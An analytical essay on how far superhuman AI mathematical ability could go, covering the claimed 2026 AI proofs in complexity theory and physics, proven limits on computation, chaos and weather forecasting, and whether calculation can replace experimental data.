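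OpenAI now claims to have beaten it. Aaronson reports that the October release contained a method with log N raised to a power of something like 0.9999999999999. Even for as many samples as there are atoms in the observable universe, this would save less than one part in a trillion. The November 24 claim is much stronger, with a power of about 1/2 and a matching lower bound. For a million samples, √log N is about 4.5 and log N about 20, so the new method would be at most about 4.5 times faster if its constant were as small as the old method's. Nobody has shown that it is that small, and a constant five times larger would cancel the gain.

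### How often algorithms improve

Famous successes like the fast Fourier transform are subject to the same survivorship bias as famous theorems. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, 2021) uses a broader sample. It draws on 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the known methods for one problem.

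About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to change where people could use them. The share that had improved at least as fast as computer hardware was 30% for problems with a million items and 43% for problems with a billion. The share rises with size because a better exponent saves more work on larger inputs. Going from n² to n log n cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for a thousand items and about 50,000 for a million.

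The comparison rests mainly on asymptotic running times, so it may count some improvements that large constants would cancel out in practice. Measuring actual programs avoids this problem. In a 2010 report, US presidential science advisers cited an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve by linear programming in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is a single example, and Grötschel had good reason to pick an impressive one.

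How much a superhuman prover could add depends on why half of the algorithm families stopped improving. Some, such as comparison sorting, have reached a proven limit that no prover can beat. Others may have stalled because nobody had a good idea or enough interest, and a machine that can work on thousands of problems at once might achieve a lot with those. Sherry and Thompson's figures don't distinguish between these two groups.

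### Can refinement make a galactic algorithm practical?

People who expect a lot from the new results can reply that the first version of an algorithm is often impractical, and linear programming supports them. Dantzig's simplex method is usually fast, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which its number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method always takes polynomial time. It was much slower than the simplex method in practice, but it showed that a polynomial method was possible. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar found a different polynomial method that was also fast on real problems. Its descendants are now standard in commercial software, alongside the simplex method.

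Matrix multiplication is the obvious evidence against the idea that better algorithms on paper bring practical power. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached an exponent of about 2.376 in the late 1980s. Nearly forty years of refinement lowered it by about 0.005, and nobody uses these algorithms to multiply matrices in practice. Researchers were mostly trying to lower the exponent and paid little attention to the constant factors in the running time.

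AI models have already begun to refine the 2026 results. In a paper that appeared three days after Anthropic's, Majdoddin and the Claude models lowered the crossover size for formulas with one clause per variable from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420. That is still about 10^126 clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The paper also proves, within a simplified model of the running time, that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can speed up general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables, whatever its constants. A usable algorithm would have to save much more at each level, which requires a new kind of construction. Majdoddin identifies one that the proof does not rule out, but argues that it would not be enough by itself.

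A machine has better prospects of improving an algorithm when the program already runs, or when someone can count its steps exactly. AlphaEvolve can measure the speed of a kernel thousands of times and keep every small gain. The circuits for breaking RSA described earlier were also a good target, because researchers could count the gates even though no machine can run those circuits yet. A galactic algorithm is much harder for a machine to improve, because nobody can time it and a tenfold improvement in its constant makes no visible difference. Khachiyan's result was useful in another way, because it showed others that their search was not hopeless. The refutation of ETH may do the same for 3-SAT, and a machine can start on that search before anyone understands the first proof.

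## Limits that mathematical insight cannot remove

There may be no practical algorithm for 3-SAT, however good the mathematician looking for it. Mathematicians have proved some limits on computation, and greater ability cannot change those. Other limits depend on conjectures, such as that P differs from NP, which a better mathematician might prove or disprove. Even with a perfect theory, no one could predict the weather or other chaotic systems far ahead without better measurements than anyone has.

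### Limits with a proof

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose such a program H existed. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H's answer is "stops" and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

Polynomial equations have a similar limit. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. OpenAI claims the same for solutions in fractions in one of its October papers, a question Aaronson calls arguably the biggest open problem in computability theory. He says that only some of the October papers have Lean proofs, and does not say whether this one does.

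These theorems rule out a single procedure for all cases, but they rarely stop anyone from solving a particular case. Nobody knew whether x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 had a solution in whole numbers until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one with 17-digit numbers. People can also choose which cases they deal with. An engineer who needs a program that is certain to stop can write one in which every loop runs a fixed number of times.

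The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, adds a time limit to Turing's argument. It shows that some problems with an input of size n can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n². It also shows that others take exponential time, so no mathematical insight will produce a polynomial-time method for them. One example is perfect play in a version of chess where the board can grow to n × n squares with more pieces. This limit doesn't apply to real chess, which has only 64 squares, and programs beat every human player without playing perfectly.

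Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can find one marked item among N with about √N checks. Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum method that can only check items does fundamentally better. Finding a cipher's 256-bit key this way therefore takes about 2¹²⁸ checks, or about 10²² years at a billion checks a second. Dividing the keys among a million quantum computers shortens this only by a factor of 1,000. The proof covers only blind search, so someone who finds a weakness in the cipher's design may still break it faster.

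The one-time pad has no mathematical weakness to find, as Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s. He also proved that any cipher with the same perfect secrecy needs a secret key at least as long as the message, so even a superhuman mathematician could not give defenders that secrecy with a shorter key.

### P against NP

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. 3-SAT is one of many problems called NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP.

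If P equals NP, almost all cryptography would be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice", as the former NIST cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin. An algorithm that would work in that case has been known since 1973, when Leonid Levin described it. It runs every possible program side by side, gives shorter programs more time, and checks their answers. It would find solutions in polynomial time whenever they exist. But if the best program is 1,000 bits long, Levin's method can be slower than that program by a factor of around 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

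Most computer scientists expect P and NP to be different. This is hard to prove because a proof has to exclude every possible fast algorithm, including ones that make no sense to us. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives a deliberately silly example. The algorithm computes a list of numbers called eigenvalues from a network, then reports that the network has a large group of mutually connected points if two eigenvalues at prime-numbered positions in the list differ by enough. This obviously fails, but a proof that P ≠ NP has to rule it out along with infinitely many others.

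Fortnow predicted in June that nobody, human or machine, would settle the P versus NP question in his lifetime. On November 25 Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". He reports that his confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and was back at 96% by November 24. These small changes seem reasonable, since the new 3-SAT algorithm is still far from polynomial time.

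A proof that P ≠ NP would not guarantee that any cipher is secure. It would show that every algorithm for 3-SAT is slow on some formulas, but a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key.

### Assumptions that fell and assumptions that held

ETH was widely believed, and hundreds of studies in computer science and biology relied on it, according to The Standard. If the laboratories' proofs are right, it was one of three popular hardness assumptions that were disproved in October. *A More Impressive Use of AI then Proving the Unique Game Conjecture* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the other two, which were that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³. Anthropic's model found methods with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. For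 a million numbers, the first method saves only about 1% of the steps, even if its constant factor is no worse.

When an assumption fails, the results that depend on it are no longer proved, but Fortnow points out that they may still be true. For example, the best methods for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of n cities) still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

Two other results from October and November showed instead that certain shortcuts do not exist. One concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that each has more than six billion terms when written out for a 13 × 13 table.

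Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a computer can turn most of the table into zeros and compute the determinant in about n³ steps. The same subtraction changes the permanent, and the best known methods for computing the permanent take roughly 2ⁿ steps. For a 100 × 100 table, that is about a million steps for the determinant and 10³⁰ for the permanent.

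In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, meaning that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in polynomially many steps. VP is roughly the class of polynomials that such methods can compute in that many steps, and VNP contains VP and also includes the permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI released Lean-backed proofs of the conjecture on November 23, and Anthropic's has passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. But Anthropic warned in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked the proof. The formal statement is short enough that an error in it should be easy to spot, so the theorem is probably right.

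The theorem rules out much less for tables of ordinary size than it seems to. Anthropic's minimum number of steps grows like exp((ln n)^(4/3)), with an unspecified constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1, a 100 × 100 table needs at least about 2,100 steps, fewer than it takes to read its 10,000 entries. With the same constant, the minimum passes n³ only for tables with more than about 500 billion rows. Approximation can also get around the theorem. In 2001, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a polynomial-time method that estimates the permanent of tables without negative numbers to any desired accuracy.

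Proving VP ≠ VNP does not settle whether P equals NP. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the proofs go far beyond earlier techniques, while Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the P versus NP problem still needs new methods.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about finding approximate solutions to systems of equations such as x − y = 3, in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime p. If all the equations can be true together, the system is easy to solve, because choosing a value for one variable determines the values of those linked to it. When only 99% can be true together, following the equations from variable to variable soon leads to a false one, and the error spreads. Khot conjectured that, for a large enough p, even satisfying 1% of the equations in such a system is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method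 for doing so would make P equal to NP.

OpenAI's proof therefore rules anything out only if P ≠ NP. In that case, it sets the exact limit on how good fast approximations can be for many practical problems. One such problem is splitting a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time method that guarantees, on average, about 87.8% of the maximum number of such links. If the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee 88% for every network.

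OpenAI released the proof on October 6 with a Lean version. Dana Moshkovitz then studied it closely with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and others, and presented it in talks, but one talk was still titled "Proved (!!?)" (Aaronson 2026, *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*). Most of the October papers have had less human scrutiny than this proof.

### Hard problems that people solve anyway

The standard reply to hardness results is that they concern the worst case. The huge formulas that come from chip design are usually far from the worst case. The programs that solve these formulas guess a value for one variable at a time and work out what follows, until they reach a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, a program traces which guesses caused it and adds a new clause that forbids them together. In a formula that describes a real chip, one such clause can rule out a huge number of settings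 of the variables. Fortnow expects that no version of the ETH algorithm will ever beat these solvers in practice.

Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the type of reasoning behind ordinary SAT solvers needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Such a solver can fail with only a few dozen pigeons, though a child can see the answer by counting. In this case a mathematical idea does remove the difficulty, because a solver that can count handles the problem easily.

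Fortnow goes further and asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that other methods cannot already do. He calls the present situation "Optiland", where people get most of the benefits of P = NP and still have secure ciphers. I don't think this is settled, because a good answer to a design problem can still be far from the best one, and often nobody knows how far. But he is right to make an exception for codes, because engineers can rely on the structure of chip designs, whereas cipher designers choose random keys to leave attackers as little structure as possible.

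### Chaos and the limits of measurement

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If δ is the error in the starting measurement, Δ is the largest error a forecaster can tolerate and λ is the rate of growth, the forecast stays useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Suppose the starting temperatures are wrong by 0.5 degrees and a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 4 degrees. The error has to double three times, so the forecast lasts six days. Measuring the starting temperatures a thousand times more accurately would add (ln 1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days, and a further thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more.

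The prediction horizon is sometimes long. In the solar system, errors grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every five million years. At that rate, a 15-metre error in the Earth's position takes about 115 million years to grow ten-billion-fold, to the Earth's distance from the sun.

Weather may not be predictable even 20 days ahead. In *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors grow faster at smaller scales. An error in a thunderstorm grows within hours, while one in a storm system a thousand kilometres wide takes days. Errors also spread from each scale to larger ones. Suppose they take five days to spread to the largest weather patterns from patterns half that size, and each step further down in size takes 0.63 times as long as the step above it. The ratio comes from the standard theory of turbulence,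 but the five days are illustrative.

| Halvings of the smallest scale observed | Horizon if every step takes 5 days | Horizon if smaller steps are faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 5 days |
| 2 | 10 days | 8.1 days |
| 5 | 25 days | 12.2 days |
| 10 | 50 days | 13.4 days |
| No limit | No limit | 13.5 days |

Ten halvings make the observations about a thousand times finer. In the last column, the fifth to tenth halvings together add less than two days, and no amount of data can extend the forecast past 13.5 days. Whether the atmosphere behaves like this depends on how its energy is spread across scales. Aircraft measurements fit Lorenz's assumption below a few hundred kilometres but not at larger scales, where the steps should be more equal in duration. That makes the forecast horizon longer but still finite, because there are only a few steps at those scales.

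Simulations with detailed physical models support a limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, found that making the starting errors ten times smaller would extend forecasts by up to five days. If errors doubled every two days, the same reduction would add 6.6 days.

### Tests with machine-learning weather models

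Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of past weather. For twice-daily forecasts throughout 2020, they ran the model, compared its forecast with the actual weather, and calculated how to adjust the starting conditions to reduce the error. Repeating this many times cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, and the forecasts had some skill beyond 30 days.

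Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used the weather that came afterwards. To test whether the adjustments brought the starting conditions closer to the truth or only compensated for GraphCast's faults, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather. Its error fell by at most 21%, at four days, so much of the gain seems specific to GraphCast.

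Such models can also misjudge the limit. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) gave Pangu-Weather very small starting errors. The errors lacked the rapid early growth seen in physical models, which made it wrongly appear that weather has no limit to its predictability. GraphCast is also too coarse to represent individual thunderstorms, where Lorenz expected errors to grow fastest. Its 30-day result is therefore weak evidence against his argument. The GraphCast experiment is better evidence that more accurate starting data would improve forecasts within the two weeks.

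### Better than rivals

Heninger (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argues that chaos will keep some things unpredictable for any AI system. In pinball, for example, if each bounce multiplies an error by five, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to more than two centimetres in 12 bounces, nearly the width of the ball. More intelligence barely helps, because measuring the ball five times more accurately lets you predict only one more bounce.

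But good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim again, so they only have to predict the next shot instead of 12 bounces. Frequent correction works in other chaotic systems too. If errors double every two days and someone corrects them every six hours, they grow by only 9% between corrections. This requires a means of control strong enough for the system. A farmer can protect tomatoes from the rain with a greenhouse, but nobody can build one big enough to cover a coastline.

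Gaining power over others may also require only a slightly better forecast than theirs. In June 1944 Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel, and the invasion of Normandy went ahead. German forecasters had far fewer observations from the Atlantic and expected the bad weather to continue. The Allied forecast covered only a day or two, well inside Lorenz's horizon. But the Allies' advantage came largely from data, which better mathematics would not have given the Germans.

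How much advantage a superintelligence could gain therefore depends on how close its rivals already are to the limit. Weather services can make useful forecasts about ten days ahead. If the limit is two weeks, a perfect forecaster would be only a few days ahead of them, which would be valuable to an army or an energy trader but hardly decisive. In codebreaking and optimisation, nobody knows how far current methods are from the best possible ones, so a superintelligence might still gain a large advantage despite the limits. For wars and elections, nobody has measured how quickly forecasting errors grow.

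## Whether mathematics can replace experimental data in physics

Physicists don't yet know all the fundamental laws, but they have several times predicted something by calculation before anyone observed it. An AI system that could do this at will would save much slow and expensive experimental work, and its owner might develop new technology before any rival. Such a system is more likely to be possible if the past predictions started from little experimental data.

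### Calculation before observation

By the 1840s Uranus had drifted up to two arcminutes from its calculated path. The French mathematician Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. On September 23, 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin looked there and found Neptune within an hour, about one degree from the predicted place. Le Verrier had used Newton's law of gravity and more than 150 years of recorded positions, because astronomers had been recording Uranus since 1690, at first thinking it was a star. Even so, the data let him determine Neptune's direction far more accurately than its distance. He calculated that its orbit was about 36 times as wide as the Earth's, but it is about 30 times as wide.

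Le Verrier then tried the same method on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts every century, and the pull of the known planets could not explain 38 arcseconds of that shift (the modern figure is 43). In 1859 he proposed that one or more small bodies orbited inside Mercury's path. Astronomers named the missing planet Vulcan and reported several sightings, but none was confirmed.

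In November 1915 Albert Einstein explained the shift with general relativity, in which mass curves space and time. His theory adds a shift per orbit, in radians, of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the longest width of the orbit, and e a measure of how far the orbit is from a circle. For Mercury this is about 0.104 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, which makes 43 arcseconds, with nothing left to adjust. Le Verrier's mathematics was sound both times. But it could not tell him whether a planet was missing or Newton's law was wrong.

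Einstein had plenty of data when he developed general relativity, which is often held up as a triumph of pure thought. Experiments on light and electricity had led him to special relativity. Loránd Eötvös had shown, to better than one part in ten million, that different materials fall at the same rate. Einstein could also check his equations against the measured orbit of Mercury. He made a new prediction that the sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, which British expeditions tested during the eclipse of 1919.

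Paul Dirac's prediction of antimatter also came from combining theories that already rested on experiments. In 1928 he found an equation for the electron that satisfied both quantum mechanics and special relativity, and it reproduced details of hydrogen's spectrum that physicists had measured years before. In relativity, the energy E of a particle with mass m and momentum p satisfies E² = p²c² + m²c⁴, so E can be negative as well as positive. Dirac could not discard the negative solutions. He first tried to connect them with the proton, but the mathematics required a particle with the electron's mass, and the proton is 1,836 times heavier. In 1931 he therefore predicted a new particle with the electron's mass. Carl Anderson found it the next year in photographs of cosmic rays, though he had not set out to test Dirac's idea.

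The Higgs boson took much longer to find. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills had built a theory of forces from a principle of symmetry. In February 1954, Wolfgang Pauli asked Yang what mass the theory's force carriers had, and Yang couldn't answer, according to 최's *양-밀스 방정식이 뭐기에?*. Massless carriers produce a long-range force, as in electromagnetism, but experiments had shown that nuclear forces act only over tiny distances. In 1964, several physicists found that an extra field could give the carriers mass. Experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider found that field's particle, the Higgs boson, in 2012. They had to search a wide range of masses because the theory had not fixed the particle's mass.

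### Theories that ran ahead of the evidence

Supersymmetry predicts a partner for every known type of particle. Its mathematics is elegant, and it would explain why the Higgs boson is so light if the partners are not too heavy. Many theorists therefore expected the LHC to produce some soon after it opened, but physicists there have found none. Their results imply that, in the simplest versions of the theory, the partner of the gluon (the carrier of the strong nuclear force) would have to be more than 2,000 times as heavy as a proton. Supersymmetry could still be true, because even its minimal version has about 100 adjustable numbers, which theorists can set so that the partners are too heavy for the LHC to produce.

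String theory leaves even more possibilities open. It replaces particles with tiny strings and usually needs six extra dimensions, curled up too small to see. A common estimate is that there are 10⁵⁰⁰ ways to curl them up, each with its own particles and forces. If measuring a constant to one part in a thousand ruled out all but about one in a thousand candidates, 25 such measurements would still leave around 10⁴²⁵. A superhuman mathematician might prove that most of these are inconsistent, or work out what the others predict, which physicists usually can't do now. Choosing among the consistent ones would still require more measurements.

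### A few frames of video

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is a well-known argument that a good enough reasoner needs much less data than human scientists do. In the story, stars flicker in a code, and a very intelligent human civilisation receives 4,194,304 bits in about six weeks. The bits form a picture of a world with different physics. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and by the third the humans can work out how things accelerate.

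Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though he does not claim that it would be sure. He reasons that one bit can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and that humans come nowhere near this limit. An ideal reasoner would consider every law that a computer could simulate, give simpler laws more weight, and discard those that don't fit the data.

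In April 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed reply on the discussion forum LessWrong. In it, titotal grants that a few frames might reveal solid objects, three dimensions and constant acceleration, but argues that later frames add little because they mostly repeat the earlier ones. Falling apples also seem to count against Newton's theory that all masses attract each other, since two apples fall side by side without visibly moving together. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. (The reply gives a smaller distance because of an error in the acceleration.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and shelter from draughts to measure such a force.

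The frames also fit many other laws. Under Newton's law, the Earth's pull weakens with the square of the distance from its centre. Under a simpler rival law, the pull is the same everywhere. Both laws have an apple falling about 1.8 metres in 0.6 seconds. It falls farther under Newton's law by g²t⁴/12R, where g is the acceleration at the start, t the time and R the Earth's radius. The difference is about 0.16 micrometres, some 6,000 times too small to see if one pixel of the webcam covers a millimetre. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence isn't enough to tell which theory is right. The moon's motion is enough to rule out the rival law. The moon is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, so Newton's law gives it an acceleration 3,600 times smaller, about 0.0027 metres per second squared, which matches what astronomers observe.

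Real astronomers were once in the same position with Mercury's orbit. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that the unexplained shift would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. The hypothetical planet Vulcan, Hall's exponent and general relativity could all account for the same 43 arcseconds a century. Hall's law would also have turned the moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds a century, and better calculations of the moon's motion ruled that out in the early 1900s.

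Yudkowsky has a stronger case than titotal allows. One of the rival explanations in titotal's reply, that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, is close to the idea Einstein started from. Physicists later showed that, given special relativity and quantum mechanics, a force with a certain kind of massless carrier has to behave like general relativity at low energies. Mathematics can therefore narrow the options a great deal, but physicists needed evidence beyond falling apples to arrive at special relativity and quantum mechanics. In Yudkowsky's story, too, the humans eventually read the aliens' physics papers and learn from their experiments.

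titotal agrees that an AI could find the laws much faster than people did if it had the same data. A real system would have most of the published data in physics, so it matters more how many discoveries are already there for someone to notice. There have certainly been some in the past. Galileo recorded Neptune in his notebooks in 1612 and 1613, more than two centuries before Galle, and took it for a star.

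### What the Navier–Stokes proof means for fluids

The fluid in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof starts at rest, and an external force makes it blow up. El Món's *OpenAI presenta la seva solució al misteri matemàtic de 90 anys* describes the mechanism as a vortex whose core narrows and stretches while it spins faster and faster. The total energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks so quickly. If a whirl becomes ten times smaller in every direction and ten times faster, each cubic centimetre has 100 times the energy, but the volume is 1,000 times smaller, so the whirl's total energy falls to a tenth.

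The equations in the prize problem would stop describing real water long before the speed became infinite. Suppose a whirl one centimetre wide turns at one metre per second, and its speed doubles each time its width halves. (This rate is an illustration, not the one in the proof.) When the whirl is about 7 micrometres wide, which is still more than 20,000 molecules across, it is moving at 1,500 metres per second, the speed of sound in water. The equations assume that nothing can compress the fluid, which is a bad approximation at that speed. At the width of one molecule, the whirl would be moving at a tenth of the speed of light. The equations also treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its atoms, so they no longer describe the water at that size.

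The force is also artificial. Howlett reports that on September 17 three mathematicians posted a proof that the blow-up disappears without the force, and that OpenAI's method works only with a force unlike anything in nature. Most specialists cared more about the problem without a force, which is still open.

Engineers already knew that the equations were approximate. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Florian Schaefer of New York University told Kovac that the approximation only needs to be good enough where people use it. Computer simulations of wings and weather divide the fluid into cells and have worked for decades without an answer to the prize problem. The techniques in the proof might eventually improve these simulations, but nobody has shown how.

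### What the Yang–Mills proof covers

Yang–Mills theory underlies the Standard Model, which describes all the known particles and every force except gravity. OpenAI claims that the theory exists, meaning that it makes sense as exact mathematics, without the approximations physicists use. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes the company as dating the prose proof to September 9 and the end of the Lean formalisation to October 16.

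The committee reviewing the 1,147-page manuscript said on November 10 that it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, its members had checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, but did not claim to understand the prose fully. They released the Lean code first and published the manuscript only after criticism.

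No prediction that physicists use depends on this proof. They add up a series of ever smaller corrections, or replace space and time with a grid of points and run a simulation. In 2008 a grid simulation reproduced the proton's mass to within a few per cent. The programs give the same numbers whether or not anyone has proved that the theory exists. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that the result is a "very important milestone" but unlikely to change how physicists work.

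The proof does not include the mass gap, the claim that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero. 최 notes that computer calculations already strongly support the gap. Witten thinks a proof of it might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons. He guesses that such a proof is far off, because OpenAI's model could build on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, but nothing similar exists for the mass gap.

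Even the existence half is in dispute. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI used a compactness argument and that the official rules do not accept one by itself. Compactness shows that some of the approximations on ever finer grids approach a limit, but not that they all approach the same one. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on has one part that settles at 0 and another that settles at 1. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, OpenAI's paper acknowledges that it doesn't prove the limit for infinite space is unique. The disagreement is about what the prize problem requires, so Lean can't resolve it.

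OpenAI also claims an existence proof for a "unified completion of the Standard Model". In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit identifies it as a version of the SU(5) theory that has no Higgs field. Proving that a theory exists mathematically does not show that it describes nature, as the history of SU(5) illustrates. Its simplest form, from 1974, implied that protons decay after roughly 10³¹ years on average. About 3,000 tonnes of water contain 10³³ protons, so around 100 of them should decay each year. In the 1980s experimenters watched that much water and found no sign of proton decay.

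### A quantum theory of gravity

Physicists trying to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics don't have an agreed statement to prove. On November 25 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI with a Stanford affiliation, posted a proposal he had developed over several months with GPT-6 Astra. The work used about 400 million tokens, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026). He chose the question and the physical assumptions, and the AI agents helped with calculations and alternative approaches.

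The proposal reproduces the standard formula for a black hole's entropy, which is proportional to its surface area. РБК-Україна's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* reports that the proposal also gives the first correction for large black holes, with the same coefficient that Ashoke Sen had found by another method. That is a good check on the algebra, but nobody has measured a black hole's entropy. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, the main term is about 10⁷⁷ and the correction is probably no more than about a thousand.

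According to *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), a more basic objection is that the proposal takes general relativity's independence from the choice of coordinates as an axiom, without proving that any consistent quantum theory satisfies all its requirements. The proposal also leaves out matter. To count as physics, it needs independent review and then a measurable prediction that differs from those of its rivals. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at around 10¹⁵ times the energy of an LHC collision. Kevin Goldstein of Wits University in Johannesburg told Head Topics that the best theoretical physicists will probably be machines within five years, but he still thinks a theory of quantum gravity is unlikely soon, mainly because experiments are out of reach.

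### Known laws and hard calculations

Most technology does not need new laws of physics. Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists already knew all the laws behind much of physics and the whole of chemistry, but that applying them led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". In these fields, mathematics can replace many experiments.

A water molecule has ten electrons, and its quantum state depends on three coordinates for each of them, or 30 in all. With only ten values per coordinate, a computer would have to store 10³⁰ numbers to represent that state. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density of the electrons, which depends on just three coordinates, is enough to determine the molecule's lowest energy. Storing the density at the same resolution takes 1,000 numbers. But their theorem doesn't supply the density functional, the formula that gives the energy from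 the density, and chemists have relied on approximations ever since.

At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in the energy barrier of a reaction changes its calculated speed by a factor of about five, and an error of five kilocalories per mole changes it by a factor of more than 4,000. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network as a density functional and reported errors of around one kilocalorie per mole for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms. The network's main training data came from slower, more accurate calculations, not from experiments. Reactive metals and solids are harder tests. The exact functional is probably out of reach, because Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that a fast way to compute it would solve problems that experts think are hard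 even for quantum computers. A better approximation would be enough for most purposes.

Calculations have also predicted new materials. In 2017 theorists calculated that lanthanum and hydrogen, at about two million times atmospheric pressure, would form a superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance, and that it would work up to about 280 kelvin, near room temperature. Within two years, experimenters had made the compound and found that it superconducts up to 250 to 260 kelvin. The pressure it needs makes it useless for power lines. Copper-oxide superconductors work at ordinary pressure, but experimenters found them in 1986 without a theory, and physicists still disagree about why they work. Their electrons obey the laws Dirac had in mind, so a machine that could do the calculation might find a much better superconductor.

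Researchers used computers to design the twisted magnets of Wendelstein 7-X, a German fusion device, to reduce one kind of heat loss from its plasma, the hot charged gas in which fusion happens. Experiments confirmed the reduction and showed that turbulence caused much of the remaining loss.

Turbulence takes a lot of computation to simulate because energy passes from large eddies to very small ones. The number of points in a full simulation grows roughly as Re^(9/4), and the total work as Re³, where Re, the Reynolds number, rises in proportion to speed and size. A wing with Re = 10⁷ needs about 6 × 10¹⁵ points, and doubling the speed multiplies the work by eight. Engineers therefore approximate the small eddies and test the result in a wind tunnel. Justin Beroz, who runs a turbulence company and so has an interest in the figure, told Kovac that a new airliner can cost $30 billion and that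 roughly half goes on physical prototypes and tests. If he is right, a method that eliminated half of that prototyping and testing would save about $7.5 billion per design.

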